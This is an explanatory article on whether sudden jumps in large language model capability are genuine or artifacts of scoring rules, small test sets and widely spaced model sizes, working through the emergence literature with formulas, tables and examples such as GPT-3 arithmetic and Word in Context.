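# How to tell a real jump in AI capability from an artifact of the plot

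## What does it mean to say that a capability appeared suddenly?

Large language models are programs that predict text. When researchers test models of increasing size on a task such as adding three-digit numbers, the score often improves gradually. On some tasks, the score stays flat through several sizes, close to the level of guessing, and then climbs steeply. This pattern on a plot is called a jump. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about what jumps mean. Some see them as a sign that large models acquire new kinds of abilities, while others attribute them to how people scored, selected or plotted the models.

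### From training run to scaling curve

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the tokens so far into those probabilities. During pretraining, a computer works through a large body of text and adjusts the parameters little by little, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that this takes. A common estimate is

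C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, came in several sizes. The version with 13 billion parameters took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which by this formula means about 300 billion tokens.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a token with p = 0.1 contributes 2.30, so lower is better. As training compute C grows, the loss L falls smoothly, approximately following the power law L = a × C^(−b), with a and b fitted to the data. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

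*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) contrasts the smooth fall of the loss with the abrupt arrival of particular capabilities. It cites a hypothesis that would reconcile the two: models learn many separate skills, each one abruptly, and the sum of these small steps looks smooth. Three-digit sums, for example, make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could go from failing at them to solving them with hardly any change in its average loss.

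A scaling curve plots a task score against some measure of model scale. Usually each point is a separate model trained from scratch. Large training runs are expensive, so a point often rests on a single run, whose result depends partly on its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers can also plot checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved partway through training, to show how that model changed over time. When the points are separate models of different sizes, a "sudden" rise is only a large difference in score between neighboring sizes, not a change that any one model went through.

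### The 2022 definition and the arithmetic plot

The usual starting point is the definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They added that one could not have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the results of small models, and that performance is typically near random up to some threshold of scale and well above random after it.

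One example from Wei and colleagues is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. It covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, and the prompt includes two worked examples. The GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then begin to improve at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, with the 13-billion-parameter model. LaMDA, a Google model family, begins to improve only at about 10²³ FLOPs, with 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as much as on the task, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the ability.

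*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results that show how steeply accuracy on three-digit addition alone rises with model size. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8 percent, and one with 175 billion gets 80 percent. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion as the point of emergence, but a model of that size still gets more than nine in ten sums wrong. "Emerged at 13 billion" means that accuracy was first visibly above zero at that size, and most of the improvement comes between 13 billion and 175 billion.

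### Three different claims

Someone who says that arithmetic appeared suddenly in GPT-3 may mean that the score rose steeply, that nobody could have predicted the rise from smaller models, or that something new formed inside the larger model. People often switch between these meanings without noticing. The core of the 2022 definition does not mention speed, so an ability that rose gradually from zero over six orders of magnitude of scale would satisfy it. Yet the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the definition to say that abilities "appear suddenly" once scale crosses a threshold.

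A steep rise can be predictable. Suppose a task requires five independent skills, and a model fails the task if it gets any one of them wrong. If the model performs each skill correctly half the time, it completes the task 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent per skill, it completes the task 17 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, 59 percent of the time. The task score climbs much faster than the skills do, but anyone who had measured the skills separately could have computed it in advance. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe this effect but note that its practical use is limited because, for many abilities of interest, nobody has an accurate list of the component skills.

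*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes another forecasting method, by Snell and colleagues, that uses fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task). Fine-tuning makes the ability show up in weaker models than it otherwise would. They modeled how far the onset shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then forecast from small models whether an ability would have emerged in models with up to four times more compute.

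A capability can be unpredictable without rising steeply. Anwar and colleagues describe a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. On almost all of the winning tasks, performance improved again at the largest scale tested, making the curve U-shaped. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have gotten the direction wrong, however gradual the recovery was. A flat curve can also mislead. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the architectural change they had proposed. Whether a capability is unpredictable therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the model, and a claim that it is should specify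 the data and the kind of extrapolation used.

The claim about what happens inside the model is also separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which the result jumps although nothing new happens inside the model. A hidden score grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark reports a success only when that score exceeds a cutoff. The reported result therefore goes from 0 to 1 at one point, while the hidden score keeps growing at the same rate. Conversely, in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the internal circuit that solves the problem builds up gradually while the test score is still flat.

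This separation clears up an apparent disagreement in the literature. Anwar and colleagues read current usage as treating an abrupt improvement as necessary but not sufficient for emergence, while Berti and colleagues hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient. Anwar and colleagues are describing how the field applies the 2022 definition. Berti and colleagues follow an older tradition in the study of complex systems, which defines emergence by a change inside the system that makes its behavior follow a new and simpler description.

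### Breaks, steep rises and bends

"Sudden" can describe a discontinuity, a steep continuous rise, or a change of slope. Let f(s) be the average score that models of scale s would earn. The curve has a discontinuity at s₀ if a gap remains between the scores just below and just above s₀, no matter how close the two scales are. In a steep continuous rise, the gap shrinks to zero as the scales come together, though they may have to be very close before it becomes small. At a change of slope, the score has no gap but improves at a different rate on each side.

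An S-shaped curve shows how easily one can mistake a continuous rise for a break. Take

f(s) = 1 / (1 + (s₀/s)^k),

where k sets the steepness. With k = 20, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes a 25 percent increase in scale. With k = 2 it takes a ninefold increase. Neither curve has a discontinuity. Now test only two models, ten times apart in scale and on either side of s₀. On the gentler curve they score 9 and 91 percent, which on a plot already looks like a step.

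Bends are common in measures of general capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The score is plotted against time, and the bend doesn't require any single model to stand apart from its predecessors. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported a similar bend in its own version of the index. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the breakpoint. Anthropic said it could not tell from the measurement what caused the bend, and interviewed its researchers to find out.

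In physics, as Anwar and colleagues point out, a phase transition is a discontinuity in some property of a system or in one of its derivatives, so a bend can qualify but a steep, smooth rise cannot. Zhao applies this idea to models, but says that each finite family of models has a smooth curve. Only the limiting curve, which the finite ones approach as some quantity (k in the formula above) grows without bound, changes sharply. On this view, no actual set of models shows a true break.

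Measurements at a finite number of scales also cannot show by themselves that a curve is discontinuous. A continuous curve can always be drawn through the points, for example by joining them with straight segments, and so can a curve that breaks somewhere between two of them. Training another model between those two narrows the range in which a break could occur, but both kinds of curve still fit. Measurements can therefore only set an upper limit on the width of the rise. For GPT-3, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent somewhere within a 13-fold range of parameters. Concluding that this rise was discontinuous would require an assumption about how fast a continuous curve could climb, which the plot does not provide.

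### Rival explanations of one jump

For the arithmetic plot, at least seven explanations are open, and several of them may be true together.

- The scoring rule may hide progress. Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so steady improvement can stay invisible until whole answers come out right. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and Schaeffer and colleagues built a general critique on it in 2023.
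- The gaps between model sizes may be too wide. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show how the score climbed.
- The axis may create the shape. On a logarithmic axis, a score that grew in simple proportion to compute would look flat at first and then steep.
- The flat stretch may reflect the chance level. A guesser earns almost nothing on open arithmetic questions and 25 percent on questions with four options, and small gains near either floor are hard to see.
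- The training run may have been lucky or unlucky. With another seed, the 13-billion-parameter model might have stayed near zero, or a smaller one might have succeeded.
- Something other than scale may have changed with it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM had also used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.
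- A new mechanism may have formed, that is, an identifiable internal computation, such as a procedure for carrying digits, that the smaller models lacked.

Most of these explanations are consistent with the ability being real. The largest GPT-3 gets most three-digit sums right, whether or not the rise from 8 to 80 percent was sudden. An argument that a jump is an artifact can therefore cast doubt on the suddenness or on a proposed cause, but it seldom casts doubt on the capability.

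### Why warning matters for safety

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and they want to predict what the next model will be able to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that if an ability can go from absent to usable with a small increase in scale or training time, then not finding it in a smaller model or an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model.

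Whether a capability seems to appear without warning can depend on how it is scored, as in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, which raised the completion rate from zero to 30 percent. The average number of steps completed rose from 16, for the next best model, to 22. An observer who tracked steps could have seen the capability approaching, but one who tracked only completed attacks would have had no warning. Completed attacks are still what defenders have to fear, so the step count can't simply replace the completion rate. Anthropic called the model a "step-change" in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and restricted access to it.

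The question also affects how companies might agree to limit progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared capability thresholds, where developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI names perplexity (the exponential of the loss), used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity falls smoothly and is comparatively easy to forecast, but it helps predict a particular dangerous ability only to the extent that the ability improves as perplexity falls. An ability that stayed near zero up to some point and then rose steeply could become usable between two safety reviews.

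## Can the scoring rule or a small test set create a jump?

Both can create an apparent jump. A scoring rule can turn steady improvement into one, and a small test set can make the flat stretch before it look flatter than it is. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) combined both effects in a simple model and argued that they could explain the emergent abilities reported up to then. It takes more evidence to show that a metric did produce the jump on a particular task than to show that it could, and that evidence is strong for some tasks and weak for others.

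### How a smooth loss becomes a steep score

Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law,

loss(N) = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. Because the loss is −log p, the model's chance p of producing the right token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)).

Exact match gives an answer 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. If the target has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

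p^L = exp(−L × (c/N)^a).

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the target. If wrong tokens are the only errors, the expected count is L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-token answer, exact match follows the same arithmetic as the earlier five-skill task, and the two scores compare as follows.

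| Per-token success p | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token success from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. The first step adds 14 percentage points to exact match and the second adds 42. With longer answers, per-token success must get closer to 1 before exact match visibly rises, as *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves for any number of parts. Exact match stays below 5 percent until per-token success reaches 0.55 for five tokens, 0.86 for 20 tokens and 0.97 for 100.

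The formula also implies that, to reach a given exact-match score, an answer of L tokens needs a model L^(1/a) times as large as a one-token answer does. If a is 0.5, five tokens need a model 25 times as large. When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. A family of models may therefore be about halfway up the curve on a one-token task, while on a five-token task every model but the largest still scores near zero.

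On a multiple-choice test, a jump can come from the grade itself, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is a continuous alternative. It sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. If the probability of the correct option on a two-option question rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only falls from 0.605 to 0.405.

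A benchmark averages over many questions, though. If each larger model crosses the halfway mark on a few more questions, the average rises gradually even under the all-or-nothing grade. This grade makes the average jump only if models cross that mark on many questions at about the same size, and the metric doesn't explain why they would.

The derivation has two weak points. First, it assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of tokens right because it solves 70 percent of sums perfectly and gets every digit wrong on the rest. Its exact-match score is then 70 percent, not the 17 percent that independence predicts, and exact match adds no steepness. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so p^L overstates how far exact match pushes down the scores of small models. Second, the derivation relies on a power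 law that describes the average loss over ordinary text. Researchers have to measure whether the loss on sums also falls smoothly.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size under exact match, but the improvement looked gradual when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts, which suggests that treating token errors as independent was a tolerable approximation.

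Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves are irregular and that the claimed match with the mathematical model has no error bounds or statistical tests. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The correct sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), a popular account of the work, explains partial credit by noting that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. But edit distance does not reward numerical closeness, so if each digit is a token, 978 scores as well as 376. This is a fair objection to edit distance as a measure of skill. It is a weaker objection to the claim about the jump, which only requires that the error per token fall smoothly.

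For the second test, they surveyed BIG-Bench. They used a formula that compares the total gain with the typical gain between neighboring model sizes, and it flagged possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The formula only picks out candidates, so they also used hand-made labels from Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent. The labeled cases appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92 percent of the cases were under two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

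This is weaker evidence if nearly every task used one of those two metrics, because nearly every jump would then appear under them whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and that most metrics other than these two show no jumps. The remaining 8 percent of cases appeared under two other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore these cases, so we don't know whether the jumps would remain under continuous scoring.

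They did rescore some tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This evidence is more direct than the survey, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks. On one of them, about Swahili proverbs, LaMDA had not jumped under the original grade either.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier examples. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored the networks by the share of photographs with an error below a cutoff, for some cutoffs the score stayed near zero and then shot up. In a similar experiment, networks improved gradually at labeling single handwritten characters but seemed to jump when success required labeling several in a row correctly.

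The image experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but not which jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues also narrowed their claim over time. In their May 2023 preprint, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS, they called it "possibly responsible for some" of them and added that language models may well have others.

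### Is the loss on the task smooth?

Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA jumped. On all six, the loss improved among the smaller models while the score stayed near chance. But on the three tasks where models write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score took off. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the 2023 critique, Wei points out that the loss for converting phonetic script into ordinary spelling has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. He describes the loss for arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the score. A metric can account for part of such a jump, but a bend in the loss needs another explanation.

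Loss may also fall for reasons other than growing skill. On the three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave higher average log probabilities to both correct and incorrect options, because they gave fewer extreme probabilities. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 2.31 on the correct option. A model that gives both options 0.5 is no better at identifying the correct one, but its loss is 0.69. The log probabilities of correct and incorrect options eventually separated, and accuracy rose substantially at about the same model size. For these tasks, some of the smooth improvement before the jump therefore came from reduced overconfidence, not from progress in telling right answers from wrong ones.

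Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, on three tasks with written answers, and the jump stayed where it was. But a jump that persists under two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, may still come from the metric. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference text. It multiplies the four shares together, so a single zero makes the total zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word output identical to its reference, which scores 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, a version of ROUGE, another overlap score, drops sharply when the error per token rises from 5 to 10 percent. This criticism does not cover the third metric, BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

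Scores that vary continuously with the model's probabilities give better evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the jump remains whether performance is measured by the Brier score or by the probability of the correct option. It also notes that a falling Brier score does not always mean improvement, because the score depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that training runs on MMLU data still fall into separate clusters under a continuous loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metric choice explains only some reported cases, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations during individual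 training runs.

### What a score of zero can hide

The flat part of a curve before a jump often consists of scores of zero, and a zero on a short test is weak evidence that the true success rate is zero. Resolution is the smallest difference in success rate that an evaluation can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate it with a coin. After one flip, the observed share of heads can only be 0 or 1, and after two flips it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. After F flips, the share can change only in steps of 1/F. Likewise, a model's score on a 100-question test can be 0 or 1 percent but nothing in between.

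Chance makes this worse, because a model that answers 1 percent of questions correctly in the long run will miss all of 100 questions with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If the true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the true rate when a model gets every question wrong. Zero successes on 100 questions are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero on 1,000 questions with up to about 0.3 percent.

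Exact-match scoring and a small test set can together hide improvement. A model that gets 20 percent of tokens right solves a five-token task 0.03 percent of the time, and one that gets 40 percent right solves it 1 percent of the time. The second model's success rate is 32 times higher, yet both may well score zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on more items, every model scored above chance on both arithmetic tasks.

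They plotted those results on a logarithmic vertical axis, which shows small accuracies clearly but flattens large gains. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent between the last two models. Adding test items can therefore show that accuracies measured as zero were actually above zero, but it doesn't make the final climb any smaller.

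### Sampling until the model succeeds

Another way to raise resolution is to let a model try the same question many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. The method samples answers to a question until r of them pass, where r is 1 or 2, and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. It takes at most 100,000 samples (10,000 on the programming test), which lets it measure success rates near 10^−5.

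The estimate r/K is the rate that makes the observed result most likely, but with r = 1 it is too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average of 1/K is about 7 in 1,000. At such low rates, successes may also come from luck, since a random guess at a five-digit number is right about once in 100,000 tries. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 questions from a film-guessing test because the titles were common words that any model might produce by accident. They also excluded multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses would hide the small gains. A low rate on its own may mean nothing, so it is more informative to look at how the rate changes with model size.

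Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the six smaller models in each series to predict the success rate of the largest. Their simple method fits one curve to the average score. A more complex one fits a curve to each question, and also uses the loss on the correct answer where successes are too rare to fit a curve to them alone. HumanEval is a test of 164 programming problems, and a program passes a problem only if it passes every automatic check.

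| Test (model series) | Measured | Simple fit | Question-by-question fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval (2) | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.00261 | 0.00238 | 0.00311 |

The best-known result is the first row, where the elaborate prediction was off by only 0.05 percent, but this was the best of four predictions. The same method missed by 19 percent on Emoji Movie, where models guess a film from a string of emojis, and the simple method missed by 9 to 21 percent. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Still, other researchers had reported a breakthrough on Emoji Movie, and here the models improved steadily at success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

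### Tasks that bend away from the power law

PassUntil also allows a test of the power-law account. If the success rate is exp(−L × (c/N)^a), taking the logarithm twice gives

log(−log success) = constant − a × log N.

A plot of log(−log success) against the logarithm of model size should therefore be a straight line. The answer length L only affects the constant, so the test doesn't require knowing it. Hu and colleagues found nearly straight lines for HumanEval, Date Understanding and Emoji Movie.

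The same check works on GPT-3's results for three-digit addition. The three models, which Wei and colleagues list at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, scored 1, 8 and 80 percent. The slope is −0.91 between the first two points and −0.93 between the last two. Extending the line from the two smaller models predicts 79 percent for the largest, almost exactly the measured 80. Because the published figures are rounded, the forecast could have been anywhere from about 68 to 88 percent, and three points cannot establish a law. Still, one of the most cited jumps fits a power law, and someone with only the two smaller models' scores could have predicted most of the rise.

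Other tasks do not fit the power law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks from BIG-Bench in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the line bent downward, meaning that success grew faster with size than the power law predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. The other three tasks lacked usable measurements for the smallest models, which failed even after 100,000 samples. Each task had only 20 questions and at most seven model sizes, and on one of the five, two-digit arithmetic, there were signs that larger models did worse. The bends are suggestive, but a few odd measurements could change this result.

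The first of two explanations that Hu and colleagues considered is that the tasks require several steps. They proved that this can't accelerate growth if each step follows its own power law. Growth slows down because the steps that improve fastest drive the early gains and the slowest to improve holds back the later ones, unless all the steps improve at the same rate, in which case the line stays straight. Multiplying steps together can therefore produce an ordinary jump like the one in GPT-3's addition, but not an accelerated one.

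The second explanation is that a model contains several circuits, or parts of the network that carry out a computation, and any of them can solve the task. Suppose −log success is 9/N^0.1 for one circuit and 20/N for another, where N is the model's size relative to the smallest model. In the smallest model, the first circuit does better and succeeds about once in 8,000 tries. For a model ten times larger, a forecast based on that circuit gives a success rate of 0.08 percent, but the second circuit now does better and succeeds 14 percent of the time. The model's −log success therefore doesn't follow a single power law, even though each circuit's does.

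A curve that assumes two circuits fit the measurements more closely than a straight line did, but it has four adjustable parameters to the line's two, so a closer fit is expected. Hu and colleagues call their own validation superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models. If they are right about the circuits, a forecast from small models can fail without warning even when the small success rates are measured perfectly.

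### Does a smooth score help if only exact answers count?

The most common reply to the critique is that people want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, as Wei writes, and any credit for 37 would be arbitrary. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially long chains of reasoning, require every step to be right, so for them the steep curve is the one that matters in practice. This reply is compatible with the claim that the metric created the steepness, but it is an argument that the steepness matters anyway.

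Wei and colleagues pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain why the intermediate steps improve. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's −log success on three-digit addition fell about 11-fold, from 2.53 to 0.22. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an example, a model's average loss on text would fall by only about 12 percent over the same increase in compute. Part of the gap arises because ordinary text is never fully predictable, whereas a sum has a single right answer. But the metric only converts token errors into a score, so it cannot explain why errors on sums fall so much faster than errors in general. Explaining that requires looking at training and at what the model has learned.

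A smooth score is useful for forecasting if it predicts the exact one. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could, and Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critique did not explain how to predict which metrics would show a jump. Later results are more encouraging but uneven. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment with 25 training corpora in which continuous scores based on likelihood made five benchmarks over 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task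 scores from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law only 39 percent of the time. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

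## Were enough model sizes tested to tell a jump from a slope?

For most of the jumps reported in 2022, researchers tested too few model sizes to tell a jump from a slope. A better scoring rule or a longer test measures each model more accurately, but it can't show how models of sizes nobody trained would score. If one model scores 3 percent and the next larger one scores 95 percent, a gradual rise between the two sizes fits the results as well as a sudden jump anywhere between them. Schaeffer and colleagues list the metric, a small test set and too few large models as three causes of apparent jumps, but they tested only the first two.

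### How wide the gaps were

The table shows the gaps behind five reported jumps, using the sizes and training compute that Wei and colleagues list. Gopher and Chinchilla are model families from DeepMind, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully. The GPT-3 row uses only the four sizes that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Including GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version would narrow that gap to 13-fold.

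| Task | Family | Last size near the floor | Next size tested | Increase in parameters | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | 26-fold | 26-fold |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39-fold | 43-fold |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10-fold | 66-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9-fold | 9-fold |
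| BIG-Bench arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4-fold | 5-fold |

Wei and colleagues also give a scale at which each ability emerged, such as 280 billion parameters for TruthfulQA in Gopher. But the ability could have emerged anywhere between that size and the next smaller one tested. A Gopher model with 20 billion parameters might also have scored above chance, which would have lowered the figure by a factor of 14.

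Wide spacing between model sizes explains less of LaMDA's jump than of the others. Google trained 13 sizes, and the arithmetic score began to rise between two that were fairly close together. But the larger of those two used five times as much training compute, partly because it also trained on more than twice as much text.

### One curve sampled at four sizes and at twelve

This example uses the S-shaped curve from earlier, f(s) = 1 / (1 + (s₀/s)^k), with k = 2 and its midpoint s₀ at 40 billion parameters. The table shows what two groups of researchers would see if one tested the four public GPT-3 sizes and the other tested twelve sizes over the same range, each 1.76 times as large as the one before.

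| Sizes tested (billions of parameters) | Scores (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0.35, 1.3, 6.7, 175 | 0, 0.1, 3, 95 |
| 0.35, 0.6, 1.1, 1.9, 3.4, 5.9, 10, 18, 32, 57, 99, 175 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 2, 6, 17, 39, 67, 86, 95 |

With four sizes, the score rises 92 points in the last step and almost none before it, while with twelve sizes no step adds more than 27 points. Only five of the twelve sizes lie between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, but they are enough to show the slope.

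One well-placed model would have been enough to rule out a single jump from floor to ceiling. On a log scale, the middle of the gap is at 34 billion parameters, where the curve gives 42 percent. For the real GPT-3, the most useful extra model would have had about 48 billion parameters, midway between 13 and 175 billion on the same scale. The power law that fits GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition predicts 47 percent at that size. A score near 8 or 80 percent would have pointed to a much sharper rise.

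Wei grants that improvement might look smooth with enough model sizes, but argues that it would still be notable that scores below some threshold are flat and extrapolating them would not predict the rise. In the worked example, this depends on how precisely someone measures the flat part. The true scores at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters are 0.11 and 2.73 percent, and anyone who knew the curve had this S-shape could calculate from them that the largest model would score 95 percent. On a 100-question test, the two models would typically get 0 and 3 questions right, which is too little to predict the next model's score well. Wei's argument is therefore strongest when the test is coarse or nobody knows the curve's shape in advance, and both are common.

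### Word in Context and the one PaLM model

Word in Context, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, has yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. PaLM came in three sizes, and Wei and colleagues report that the ability emerged at the largest, with 540 billion parameters. The plot shows a rise only because of that model. PaLM had no model between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the plot can't show whether scores rose across the whole ninefold gap or only a small part of it.

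Results from other model families seem to narrow the gap. The largest PaLM used 4.5 times as much compute as the largest Chinchilla, so the rise would fall within that range if compute were comparable across families. But *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters, almost as many as the largest PaLM, scored only 51 percent with one example in the prompt, so parameter count alone doesn't explain PaLM's result. With several examples, the same model scored 58 percent and GPT-3 scored 55, which looks more like a slope. However, Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3's small lead over chance did not hold up on the official test set.

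Smaller models can also do the task. *WiC* (2018), the paper that introduced the test, reports that BERT, a model with well under a billion parameters, scored about 15.5 points above chance after training on labeled examples. PaLM first did the task from a prompt at 540 billion parameters, but much smaller models have since done so too. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new test of the same kind with 1,185 questions, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 59 and 70 percent on it with a plain prompt. These models are newer and had extra training to follow instructions, so their scores can't be used as missing points on PaLM's curve, but they show that the task doesn't require hundreds of billions of parameters.

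Zhou and colleagues also found that part of the test's difficulty comes from how the examples were labeled. A model may treat a social club and an administrative body called a club as two meanings, while the human annotators treated them as one. When the prompt listed the possible meanings, the average score of six models rose from 68 to 72 percent. Part of any improvement on this test may therefore reflect closer agreement with the annotators about what counts as a separate meaning.

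### Filling the gaps with other people's models

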